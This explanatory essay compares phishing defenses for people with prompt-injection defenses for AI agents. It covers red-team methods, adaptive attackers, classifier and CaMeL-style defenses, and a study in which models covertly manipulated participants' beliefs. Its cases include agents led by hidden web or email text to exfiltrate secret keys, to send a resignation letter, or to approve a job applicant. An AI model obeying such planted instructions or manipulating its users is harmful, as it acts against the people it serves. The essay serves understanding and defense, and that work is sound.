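# Why defenses against the manipulation of people lag behind defenses against attacks on AI models

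## People and AI models as targets of attack

Social engineering means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them, without breaking into a machine. Swindlers practiced it long before computers, and email made it easier. In the last few years attackers have also begun to target AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that read documents, browse websites and act for a user. An attacker can mislead an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, which security researchers have called prompt injection since 2022. Developers can retrain a model and send the new version to every user, while people get training courses, warnings and spam filters. This difference is the basis for the claim that people are less well protected than models.

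### Two attacks side by side

In 2023, nearly 18,000 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center in California, received an email, apparently from human resources, announcing a new vacation and sick-time policy. The medical center had sent it as a simulated phishing message, a harmless fake used to test staff. About 31% of recipients clicked the link, according to *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). A criminal could use the same email to load malicious software onto an employee's computer or to open a fake login page that collects a password. Employees who clicked were mistaken about who had sent the email. Its content was plausible, since human resources departments do change vacation policies and send links about them.

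A defense can act at several points in an attack. A mail filter can stop the message before anyone reads it, and it probably would have done so here. The medical center had to set its Microsoft mail system to let the fake messages through, and when that setting was wrong for one group in each of two months, the system quarantined nearly all of that group's fake messages. If a message gets through, the next defense is the employee's judgment, which employers try to improve through training. After a click, the browser can still show a warning, or the login system can require something that a fake page cannot collect.

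An AI agent can be attacked through a web page that its user asks it to summarize. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested agents on pages containing a command, in text no visitor would notice, to find a file of secret keys on the user's computer and send it to an outside server. Like a phisher, the attacker wants to steal credentials, but the user need not have read or clicked anything. Attacks can also have aims other than theft. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found against its browser agent. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across that email and resigned on the user's behalf.

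Prompt injection succeeds when a model follows instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this failure to the way language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers add the separation afterwards by labelling each stretch of text with its source and training the model to give a user's words more authority than a web page's.

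Ye and colleagues found that these labels have surprisingly little effect compared with the style of the text. They put identical passages of web text under five different source labels and trained a classifier to identify the label using only the model's internal activity. Then they ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with one of OpenAI's open models. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave an 85% probability that the text was reasoning under the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers had labeled everything as the user's words. By the same mechanism, a model can treat a sentence on a web page as a user's order if it sounds like one.

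Defenses for AI agents can intervene at points similar to those for email. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains them on simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewards them for refusing to follow those instructions. It also scans incoming content with classifiers that flag likely injections. Later, an agent can ask the user to confirm before it sends an email or buys something. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) emphasizes this last stage most and borrows the idea from customer service. A company that lets its support staff give refunds expects some customers to fool them, so it caps the refunds. On this view, agents need similar limits because recognizing a well-made injection is as hard as recognizing a lie.

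Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* stresses the differences between people and language models. A drive-through worker would refuse a customer who slipped a demand for the cash drawer into a burger order. Instinct, social norms, workplace procedure and a reflex to stop and reconsider when something feels wrong all help people resist such tricks. The essay argues that language models reduce all of this context to similarity between texts, which makes them far easier to fool than people.

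That verdict depends heavily on the choice of attack. The cash-drawer demand is crude, but the same essay describes a caller who posed as a police officer and got fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. People resist strange requests from strangers fairly well, but they do much worse when the request is ordinary and someone has forged the evidence of who is asking, as with the vacation email. Models have also become more resistant. By fall 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that under 1% of attacks carried over from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models, though the team's own, stronger attacker still succeeded.

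### What the terms cover

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to make someone click a link, give up a password or send money. Official definitions are a little narrower. The eight definitions of phishing in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary are mostly about tricking people out of sensitive information. The glossary's definitions of social engineering have the same emphasis, although one also covers fraud and unauthorized access.

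Prompt injections and jailbreaks are closely related but differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model by trying to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, and the user is often the victim. NIST (2025) calls this second attack "indirect" prompt injection because it also uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users. Kurakin and colleagues treat the two as fundamentally different problems, even though some of the techniques overlap. Jailbreaks still matter for people's safety, since a fraudster may need one to get a well-guarded model to write a scam.

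A patch is a change that removes a flaw from a system and that the system's maker can copy to every instance. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists patching among the few responses that can eliminate a software vulnerability completely without removing a function. Retraining a model against prompt injection is a patch only in a looser sense, because the new version can be copied to every instance but makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection the way programmers prevented SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers stopped SQL injection by specifying in advance which part of a query is data, and a language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions.

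Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one type of manipulation. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence and succeeds only if they survive scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws nearly the same boundary and adds that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions.

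Protecting people from manipulation is harder to define than protecting an AI agent from attack. An agent that follows a web page's instructions against its user has failed, whatever the page's tone, but a person who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot may have been right to do so. A defense that prevented all such changes would also block good advice.

### Two threats to people

AI threatens people in two ways that call for different defenses. In one, a criminal uses AI to write phishing messages, clone a relative's voice or forge an identity document. The FBI counted such cases separately for the first time in its report for 2025, which lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The attack reaches its victim from outside, by email, phone or social media, so a mail provider or phone company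 can intercept it. An AI developer can also refuse to help, but only if the criminal is using its model.

In the other case, the AI system itself persuades the person, in a conversation the person chose to have. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, finance or health question, then either discussed it with a model that had a covert goal or read information cards slanted toward one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in some conversations and gave it only the goal in others. The model manipulated participants when told to, and it shifted both beliefs and behavior.

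When an AI model itself manipulates its users, there is no suspicious sender for a mail filter to catch. But the developer can retrain the model, and the fix reaches everyone who uses the new version. The developer can therefore sometimes protect people as fast as it can update the model, at least when it wants to and the manipulation comes from the model rather than from a business that has instructed it.

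An attacker can also manipulate a model into manipulating its user. NIST describes a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions that made a chatbot coax its user into revealing their name, which the chatbot then leaked.

### Four ways for one defense to lag

Whether people are worse protected than models depends on the measure used. The simplest measure is how often attacks still succeed. For phishing, this is usually the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. For models, it is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack works.

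A defense can also lag in how fast the attack success rate falls. Measuring this requires attacks of constant strength, but their strength often changes between measurements. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies credited training for a drop in click rates, when the later fake emails may have been easier to spot. In research on models, the later attacks were stronger. Fixed attacks almost never succeeded against several defenses, but success rates rose to over 90% when researchers tried adaptive attackers, who see how a defense responds and change the attack accordingly, according to Kurakin and colleagues.

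The effects of attacks are easier to measure on models than on people. A laboratory can attack a model thousands of times and let it leak realistic but fake secrets without hurting anyone. Researchers cannot ethically do real harm to people, as Akbulut and colleagues note, so they measure clicks on harmless links and small shifts of opinion instead. In their study, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds, so a developer who counts only the techniques may miss the effect. Complaint figures like the FBI's record losses but not how many attempts failed.

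The last factor is reach, meaning how quickly a fix gets to everyone who needs it. After finding the new class of attacks on Atlas, OpenAI retrained the browser agent and rolled the new version out to all its users. Ordinary software often gets fixes more slowly. Souppaya and Scarfone list patches that arrive months after the flaw becomes public, products whose makers no longer support them, and companies that must wait for a scheduled outage. By design, a lesson shown to employees when they click on a fake email reaches only those who click.

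Whether people's defenses lag has to be judged separately on each of these tests. Defenses for models could be ahead on reach and measurement, for example, and still fail against a determined attacker as often as people's defenses do.

### What repeated tries do to a low rate

A low success rate protects less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

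1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The weakest lure in the San Diego trial, a notice of a suspended email account, drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients. An attacker who sends it to 100 such people has about an 84% chance (1 − 0.982^100) of getting at least one click, which may be enough to start a break-in. With 39 recipients, the chance of a click is about even. Halving the click rate to 0.9% would still leave a 60% chance with 100 messages, and the defender would have to cut the rate to about 0.1% to bring that chance below 10%.

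This calculation assumes that responses are independent, which is doubtful in an office. One employee may report the message, leading the security team to delete it from every inbox. Some people also click more readily than others. As a rough check, employees in the San Diego data received about 7.5 messages each on average and clicked on 12.7% of them. If those clicks were independent, about 64% of employees would have clicked at least once, but only 56% did. Clicks cluster, so the formula somewhat overstates the risk when *p* stays fixed. However, an adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next message, which raises *p* and therefore the risk.

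The same arithmetic applies to attacks on models, but published rates differ in how many tries they already include. Kurakin and colleagues count the share of scenarios in which their attacker succeeds after searching through many candidate texts, so their rate already includes repeated tries. Anthropic reports that 1.4% of attacks worked against its Claude Opus 4.5 browser agent with the newest safeguards, when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. This rate is not directly comparable to the 1.8% of hospital staff who clicked on the account notice, because each of them received a single stock email, while the agent faced an attacker that could try, combine and retry techniques already known to work.

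## Arguments about why software can be patched and people cannot

The usual explanation for why people would be worse protected than AI models is that nobody can patch human judgment. Whether this holds depends on the stage of patching, because ordinary software, AI models and people are hard to patch at different stages. The stages are finding the flaw, changing its cause, testing that the change works without breaking anything else, copying it to everyone affected, and keeping it in place.

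### Ordinary software

SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command, has a straightforward fix. A parameterized query passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This works whatever the text contains, so it also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A programmer can test the fix by submitting hostile text.

The fix for SQL injection took many years to spread. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but its use peaked only around 2010, when few of the affected websites had protected themselves. According to David C, better defaults have since made the attack rare, but they came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. A safe default protects programmers even when they forget the danger.

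Companies may not install a finished patch right away, because their security teams often have to test updates for conflicts with other software first, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Protections can also lapse later. Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that had been silently disabled, leaving users no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

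### AI models

A model's weakness to prompt injection is a tendency spread across its internal numbers, so developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They find the weakness by attacking the model and reduce it through further training. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. For example, if a recruiter's AI system scores job applications, an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to approve the applicant for interview. If the model follows it, the applicant has used the recruiter's authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A list of forbidden phrases would not help much, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly.

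Training lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, so developers test it by counting successes. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The post also calls complete prevention impossible in the general case. A reader objected in the comments that the paper cited for this claim is about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair, and David C's reasoning also applies only to language models as they work now.

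The biggest advantage models have over people is that a fix can be copied. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, although people who have downloaded an open model keep the old version until they choose to change it. An agent also includes ordinary software that connects the model to email, files and databases, and each maker has to patch its own part. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, describes flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections. Fixes existed for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had disclosed privately still had none.

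Resistance also has to carry over to the next model, and developers cannot assume that it will. In the test that Schneier on Security discusses, OpenAI's less capable GPT-5.6 variants resisted less often than its most capable one, so a customer who switches to a cheaper model may lose protection.

### People

With people, even finding the flaw is difficult. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Every click opened a page with a lesson, yet employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between employees, some of whom click more readily whatever happened last time, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the lessons failed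 or that clicking becomes a habit. After allowing for these differences, a click and its lesson together increased clicking in the next campaign by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

A developer can measure the effect of retraining by running the old and new models against the same attacks, but an employer has no untrained copy of each employee and has to infer the effect of training statistically. In the university's data, training pages that marked the telltale signs in the fake email modestly increased repeat clicking, while pages that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report, could largely eliminate it. An employer who chose to mark the signs, which seems like a sensible way to teach, would probably never discover that it was the worse option.

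People can learn to detect phishing, however. Baki and Verma (2021) pooled earlier experiments in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* and found that training significantly improved detection. The evidence is thinner than the number of studies suggests, since only 37 of the 82 they reviewed could be included in the pooled calculations. Some of those studies also asked participants to label examples, which is probably easier than noticing a fake message while working. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which multitasking severely impaired detection.

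People and models differ most in how easily a lesson can be copied and how well it is retained. Each employee has to spend time learning it, an employer has to teach it again to every new hire, and people forget it at a rate that field trials have tried to measure.

### Trust, variety and consent

One argument is that human weaknesses would be hard to remove even with perfect teaching, because people need some trust to do their jobs. A clerk who believed no invoice could not pay suppliers, and hospital staff who ignored every message from human resources would miss real changes to their leave. A good patch removes a software flaw without harming the program's functions, but removing a habit that phishers exploit would often make someone worse at their job.

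This is true of models as well as people. An AI agent that disregarded everything in its user's email could not answer any of it. For both, the practical aim is to narrow what they trust. An employee can still believe that human resources changes leave policies, but open the staff website from a bookmark instead of the link in the message. People can be taught this habit, and it works even when a fake message is indistinguishable from a real one.

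Although individual learning makes people harder to patch, it also makes them harder to fool all at once. A trick that works on one copy of a model tends to work on every copy until the developer changes the model. People differ, so even the most successful lures in the San Diego hospital trial did not fool most recipients, and one suspicious colleague can alert the rest. This advantage shrinks as AI makes it easy to write a different message for each person.

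Consent is a more fundamental constraint. A developer can retrain a model overnight, but an employer may not change how employees think by methods the employees cannot examine and refuse. Akbulut and colleagues count influence that bypasses a person's reasoning as manipulation, so a "patch" for people that worked this way would itself be manipulative, even if it made them safer. That leaves methods such as explanation, practice and warnings, which people can reject or ignore. Many people would welcome help resisting fraud, so the need for consent mainly limits which methods can be used and how quickly protection spreads, rather than whether people accept any protection.

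### The cost of paying attention

People often ignore security advice, and security specialists have tended to blame laziness or ignorance. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring the advice is usually rational because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents.

By one estimate, phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents is less than three minutes' pay, so advice that takes longer than that to follow each year costs more than it could save, even if it prevents all phishing.

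Herley then repeats the comparison in time. Suppose 0.37% of users fall victim each year and each victim spends ten hours sorting out the consequences. The average user then loses

0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.

Checking web addresses for signs of fraud might take each user a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times the average time a user loses to the fraud itself. Valued at twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost the country $15.9 billion a year, while the victims' lost time costs $96 million. In general, if advice lowers the chance of a harm *H* by Δ*p*, following it makes sense only when the effort costs less than Δ*p* × *H*.

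Advice also becomes more complicated as attackers respond to it. Users first learned to distrust web addresses made of numbers, so phishers registered names that looked like a bank's with one letter changed. Users who then learned to look for the bank's correct name could still fall for an address that contained it in the wrong place. They had to remember each new rule along with most of the old ones. In software, by contrast, a programmer can replace a rule without the user having to know.

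Herley's figures are old, and the conclusion depends on them. In 2025 the FBI recorded $893 million in losses from AI-enabled scams. Divided among Herley's 180 million adults, that is about $5 each, or about 20 minutes a year at $14.50 an hour. A minute of vigilance a day would still take up roughly 18 times as much time as it could save, though many victims never complain to the FBI and general vigilance also protects against scams that do not use AI. More importantly, the FBI's figure works out at about $40,000 per complaint, while Herley's typical victim loses an afternoon or two because the bank refunds the money. Someone at risk of losing their savings may reasonably give up more than the average loss to avoid it, just as people buy insurance.

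The comparison also changes in a workplace, where the employer bears most of the damage from a break-in. If each of 18,000 employees spent a minute a day checking, over 250 working days a year, it would cost their employer about $1.1 million a year at Herley's $14.50 an hour. The employer might well consider that worthwhile if it prevented a serious break-in, but the individual employee would see only the lost minute.

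### False alarms

Harmless messages that look suspicious add to the burden of defending people against manipulation. An employee who is good at spotting phishing might receive 10,000 messages, 10 of them malicious, and catch 9 of the malicious ones (90%) while wrongly suspecting about 500 of the others (5%). Fewer than 2% of the messages the employee suspected would be malicious.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

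*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *h* is the share of malicious messages caught, *f* is the share of harmless messages wrongly suspected, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all messages that are malicious. When *b* is tiny, catching more of the malicious messages barely helps. Catching all 10 would raise the share of correct alarms only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting wrong suspicions from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 8%.

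A security course might change how well people tell malicious messages from harmless ones, and it might change how readily they suspect any message. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, treats these separately. The standard measure of ability is *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve. For this employee, *d*′ is about 2.9. A warning to be more careful may increase suspicion without improving ability. On the standard assumptions, an employee with the same *d*′ who was wary enough to catch 95% of malicious messages would also suspect 10% of harmless ones, or about 1,000 messages. If the employee were relaxed enough to raise only 10 false alarms, they would miss more than half of the malicious messages.

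At 100 messages a day, the original employee gets five false alarms a day and one malicious message every ten days. The employee would probably stop investigating each suspicion carefully. Herley found a more extreme case in the browser warnings of 2009 about faulty website certificates. As far as Herley could establish, practically all of them were false alarms, because phishing sites rarely used certificates and so did not trigger the warnings. Users who clicked past the warnings had correctly learned from experience that they were almost always false.

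Better filters make this problem worse for the people they protect. If a filter removed 9 of the 10 malicious messages, the employee would still have about 500 false alarms but on average less than one correct one. The filter would have stopped nine attacks, but the employee would find it harder to take the remaining one seriously. Software that scans messages faces the same base rate, but each check takes little computation, and the software's maker can reduce false alarms for all users at once.

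### Who bears the loss

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person causing it an externality. In Herley's argument, the externality is mostly the time that attackers and security experts take from users. For example, one spam campaign sent 350 million messages to make $2,731 in sales. If 1% reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about ten times what the spammer earned. Security advice also takes up users' time rather than the experts' own, and Herley thinks this is why experts give so much of it.

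The same reasoning applies to companies that could prevent an attack. A phone company may be able to block a fraudulent call, and a social network may be able to remove a fake advertisement, but the victim or the victim's bank usually takes the loss, so these companies may provide too little protection even when it would be cheap. Banks have had more reason to prevent some kinds of fraud. When Herley wrote, US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if it was reported within two days, and large banks promised to refund everything. Such rules give less protection to people whom a scammer has persuaded to send the money themselves, and countries are now dividing those losses in different ways.

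A bank that bears fraud losses may still not do what is best for its customers. Herley estimates that if a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 a call, the bank would spend $48 million. That is far more than its share of the $60 million in annual phishing losses. Such a bank could reasonably accept some fraud to avoid a security measure that confused its customers.

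Incentives are somewhat better aligned for AI models. The developer controls the model, and customers can compare published attack rates before choosing one. A developer whose agents kept leaking passwords would probably lose business. But the user whose password leaked suffers the direct damage, so the developer has only a partial interest in preventing it.

### Human safety problems

The examples so far involve attacks with a clear victim, such as someone who loses money or a password. The computer scientist Wei Dai has raised the broader concern that AI could corrupt what people value. The *Human-AI Safety* page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, lists Dai's posts on the subject, the earliest from December 2018.

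Dai begins with two known weaknesses of machine learning models. They can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has constructed to make them go wrong, and under distributional shift, in situations unlike those they were trained on. Dai sees no reason why human values should be exempt. People formed their moral judgments in a limited range of circumstances, and powerful AI could take them far outside that range. This could happen without an attacker. An AI sincerely trying to give people what they want might produce entertainment they cannot resist, or a moral argument that is mistaken but extremely persuasive.

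Dai expects an AI that manipulates people to have an advantage over an AI that defends them. The attacker can be trained to change people's minds, and its success can be measured by checking whether they now agree. The defender's task is much less well defined, because it must tell manipulation from useful information. It cannot get past the first step of patching, which is to identify the error, because people disagree about which changes of mind are errors. A programmer, by contrast, knows that a database should never run a visitor's text as a command.

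Other AI safety researchers have questioned the analogy because people have both instinct and explicit reasoning, and each can check the other. A person whose theory justifies something monstrous may still feel that it is wrong. Explicit reasoning has also served people fairly well in environments very different from the ones in which humans evolved, while image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai accepts that this protects people from much ordinary manipulation but doubts that it would protect them from a far more capable persuader, since instinct and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction. Another objection is that calling someone's values "wrong" requires a standard outside those values, and it is unclear what that would be.

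Dai argues by analogy and reports no experiments, so the posts cannot establish how vulnerable people are. I think the argument about measurement is more convincing than the analogy because it does not depend on human minds resembling neural networks.

### Late patches and the backlog of 2026

The contrast between software and people assumes that software gets patched, but often it is patched too late or not at all. AI has made this problem more visible by finding many more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to over 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase, so a company with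 enough staff and money can evidently speed up repair as well as discovery, but its customers still have to test and install the patches.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have found it harder to keep up. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. After seven months, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, counted nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes since September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reported 217 fixes.

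Those figures make the repair rate look worse than it is, because maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, but only 2,096 were marked as reported to a maintainer. It also counted 202 fixes, or roughly one for every ten reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. By the end of November Anthropic was giving a different count of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). On that count about 12% had a patch, so discovery is still well ahead of repair.

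Most cataloged software vulnerabilities never lead to a detected attack. Of the roughly 95,000 cataloged in 2026 by early November, the US government had listed 217 as known to be exploited. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that 44% of the exploited flaws were in internet-facing equipment and remote management tools, where regular patching alone is not enough. A security team can therefore do a lot of good by fixing a few flaws first, as long as it picks the right ones.

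Programmers can also go beyond patching flaws one at a time by using formal verification. They state exactly what a program must never do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program never does it. For example, a proof might show that an image viewer can never write outside its own memory, whatever file it opens. Such proofs have usually taken experts a great deal of work, so most software has none.

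A proof that software has a security property covers attacks that no tester has tried, but only under the conditions the proof states. It also doesn't protect companies that keep running an old version. Such proofs still add to ordinary software's advantage over language models and people, because nobody has written a precise rule for when a language model should act on a sentence in an email, and a rule for when a person should believe one would be even harder to write.

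### Changing the situation

Another objection accepts that people are hard to change but holds that this matters less because institutions can change what happens after a person makes a mistake. For example, websites used to require long, complicated passwords, partly to stop attackers from guessing them. Herley points out that if a site locks an account after several wrong guesses, a six-digit PIN can be enough against that attack. One change on the company's server can replace a rule that millions of users would otherwise have to follow.

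AI developers have reached a similar conclusion about agents. David C recommends limiting what a system can do through ordinary code, which does not depend on the model noticing an attack, and passes on the rule that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges during that time than the outsider would. Employers can limit staff similarly. If an email asks a clerk to pay a supplier through a new bank account, the payment system can require a second employee to confirm the change using a phone number already on file, so that the money stays where it is even if the clerk is completely fooled.

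A rule like this can go through all five steps of patching. A company can use its fraud records to find the weakness, change the procedure, try it in one department, and build it into the payment software for everyone. Employees do not have to remember the rule, because the software blocks payments without the confirmation. The rule delays honest payments, and criminals will look for transactions it does not cover. Managers may also switch it off when it becomes inconvenient, much as protections lapse in software.

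Institutional safeguards work best when the harm requires an action that an institution controls, such as a payment, a login or an account change. A bank, for example, can delay a transfer for a day while the customer reconsiders. These safeguards offer much less protection when an AI system persuades someone in conversation, because people can change their beliefs without anyone's approval. Nobody could impose a similar delay on a change of political opinion, or would have the right to.

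## Red-team tests of AI models

Copying a retrained model to every user only helps if the new version resists attacks better than the old one. Developers check this by red-teaming, or attacking their own systems to find weaknesses before an adversary does. They and outside researchers have published many such tests since 2025. Models have clearly improved, but the tests differ so much that their headline figures are easy to misread.

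### How a prompt injection test works

A test needs a task for the agent, a place where outside text comes in, a goal for the attacker and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. In one scenario from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a user asks an agent to book a chemistry tutoring session. The agent also has access to a health-tracking tool it does not need for this task. The agent works normally until the last step, when the researchers insert the attacker's text into the booking software's confirmation. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to log specific blood pressure and heart rate readings.

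A program scores each attempt. An agent that only tells the user about the booking scores 0. One that opens the right health tool but enters nothing scores 0.4, and the score rises with each correct reading it enters. Only a score above 0.99 counts as a successful attack. An automated attacker can use the partial scores to find which changes to the text bring it closer to success.

The researchers deliberately chose harmless goals. Most earlier tests used obviously malicious ones, such as stealing data, which a model might refuse because they are harmful, even if it had already begun to follow instructions from the wrong source. A request to log someone's blood pressure would not be refused for that reason. The resulting rates probably overstate how often the same attacker could do serious damage, but they are still relevant to security because an attack can be made up of harmless steps.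 Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

An attacker who can try many times is much more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on the model's testing, describes a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attack attempts at each. With extended thinking turned on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 33%. The lower figure is the better guide to a single attack, and the higher one to a persistent attacker.

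### Training, screening and restricting

Developers can train a model to ignore injections, screen its inputs and outputs, or restrict what it can do after an injection has fooled it. In training, they can reward the model for ignoring planted instructions and also teach it to separate instructions from data more sharply. Kurakin and colleagues describe the GPT-Red system as a step beyond earlier trained attackers. In this system, training against the attacking model also makes the defending model more robust.

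Anthropic screens incoming text with separate classifiers, which it calls "probes". Some of its products add an "auto mode", in which a second classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both checks. Anthropic expects the two to fail independently, which would make the combination very strong, though a request that looks ordinary enough might get past both for the same reason.

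Restriction works even if the model and the classifiers miss the attack. CaMeL, for example, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program. The other reads emails, web pages and other outside text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks which data came from outside and checks each action against a set of rules. If a user asks the agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague, a sentence hidden in the minutes cannot add a step that forwards the user's passwords, because the plan was written before either model read the minutes.

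This is closer than training is to how programmers fixed SQL injection, because it keeps commands and outside text apart no matter what the text contains. But hidden text can still cause the second model to write a false summary, which the user may believe. Some tasks also can't be planned in advance. If a user tells an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email asks, the agent has to take instructions from the email, and someone must decide which ones are acceptable.

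### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Early tests, including the widely used AgentDojo, used the same prewritten attacks on every model. By mid-2025, these attacks had largely stopped working against the newest models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Many defenses also had reported attack success rates near zero.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) showed that this success was mostly an artifact of the tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting its methods to each one. It used automated search, models trained by trial and error to find attacks, and a contest with more than 500 people. All twelve defenses failed, most of them more than 90% of the time.

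Two of the defenses changed the text that the model receives. One marked off the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the outside text so that the model would keep following it. Prewritten attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the contestants found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. The defenses had blocked known attacks without removing the weakness those attacks exploited, much as an employee might learn to recognize familiar phishing emails but still be fooled by new ones.

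The 90% success rate may overstate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much it would cost. They also tested each defense on its own, while companies can combine several. But testing a defense only against old attacks reveals little about how it will handle new ones, and developers have since moved toward adaptive tests. That same autumn, another team trained a model to write injections that worked against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, then among the best models available.

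### Two Gray Swan tests

The security firm Gray Swan runs tests that several developers use, and its figures for Anthropic's models appear to show large progress. Against Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded, as did 33.6% of attackers given ten attempts and 63% of those given a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate for Opus 5, from July 2026, was 2.0% within 15 attempts.

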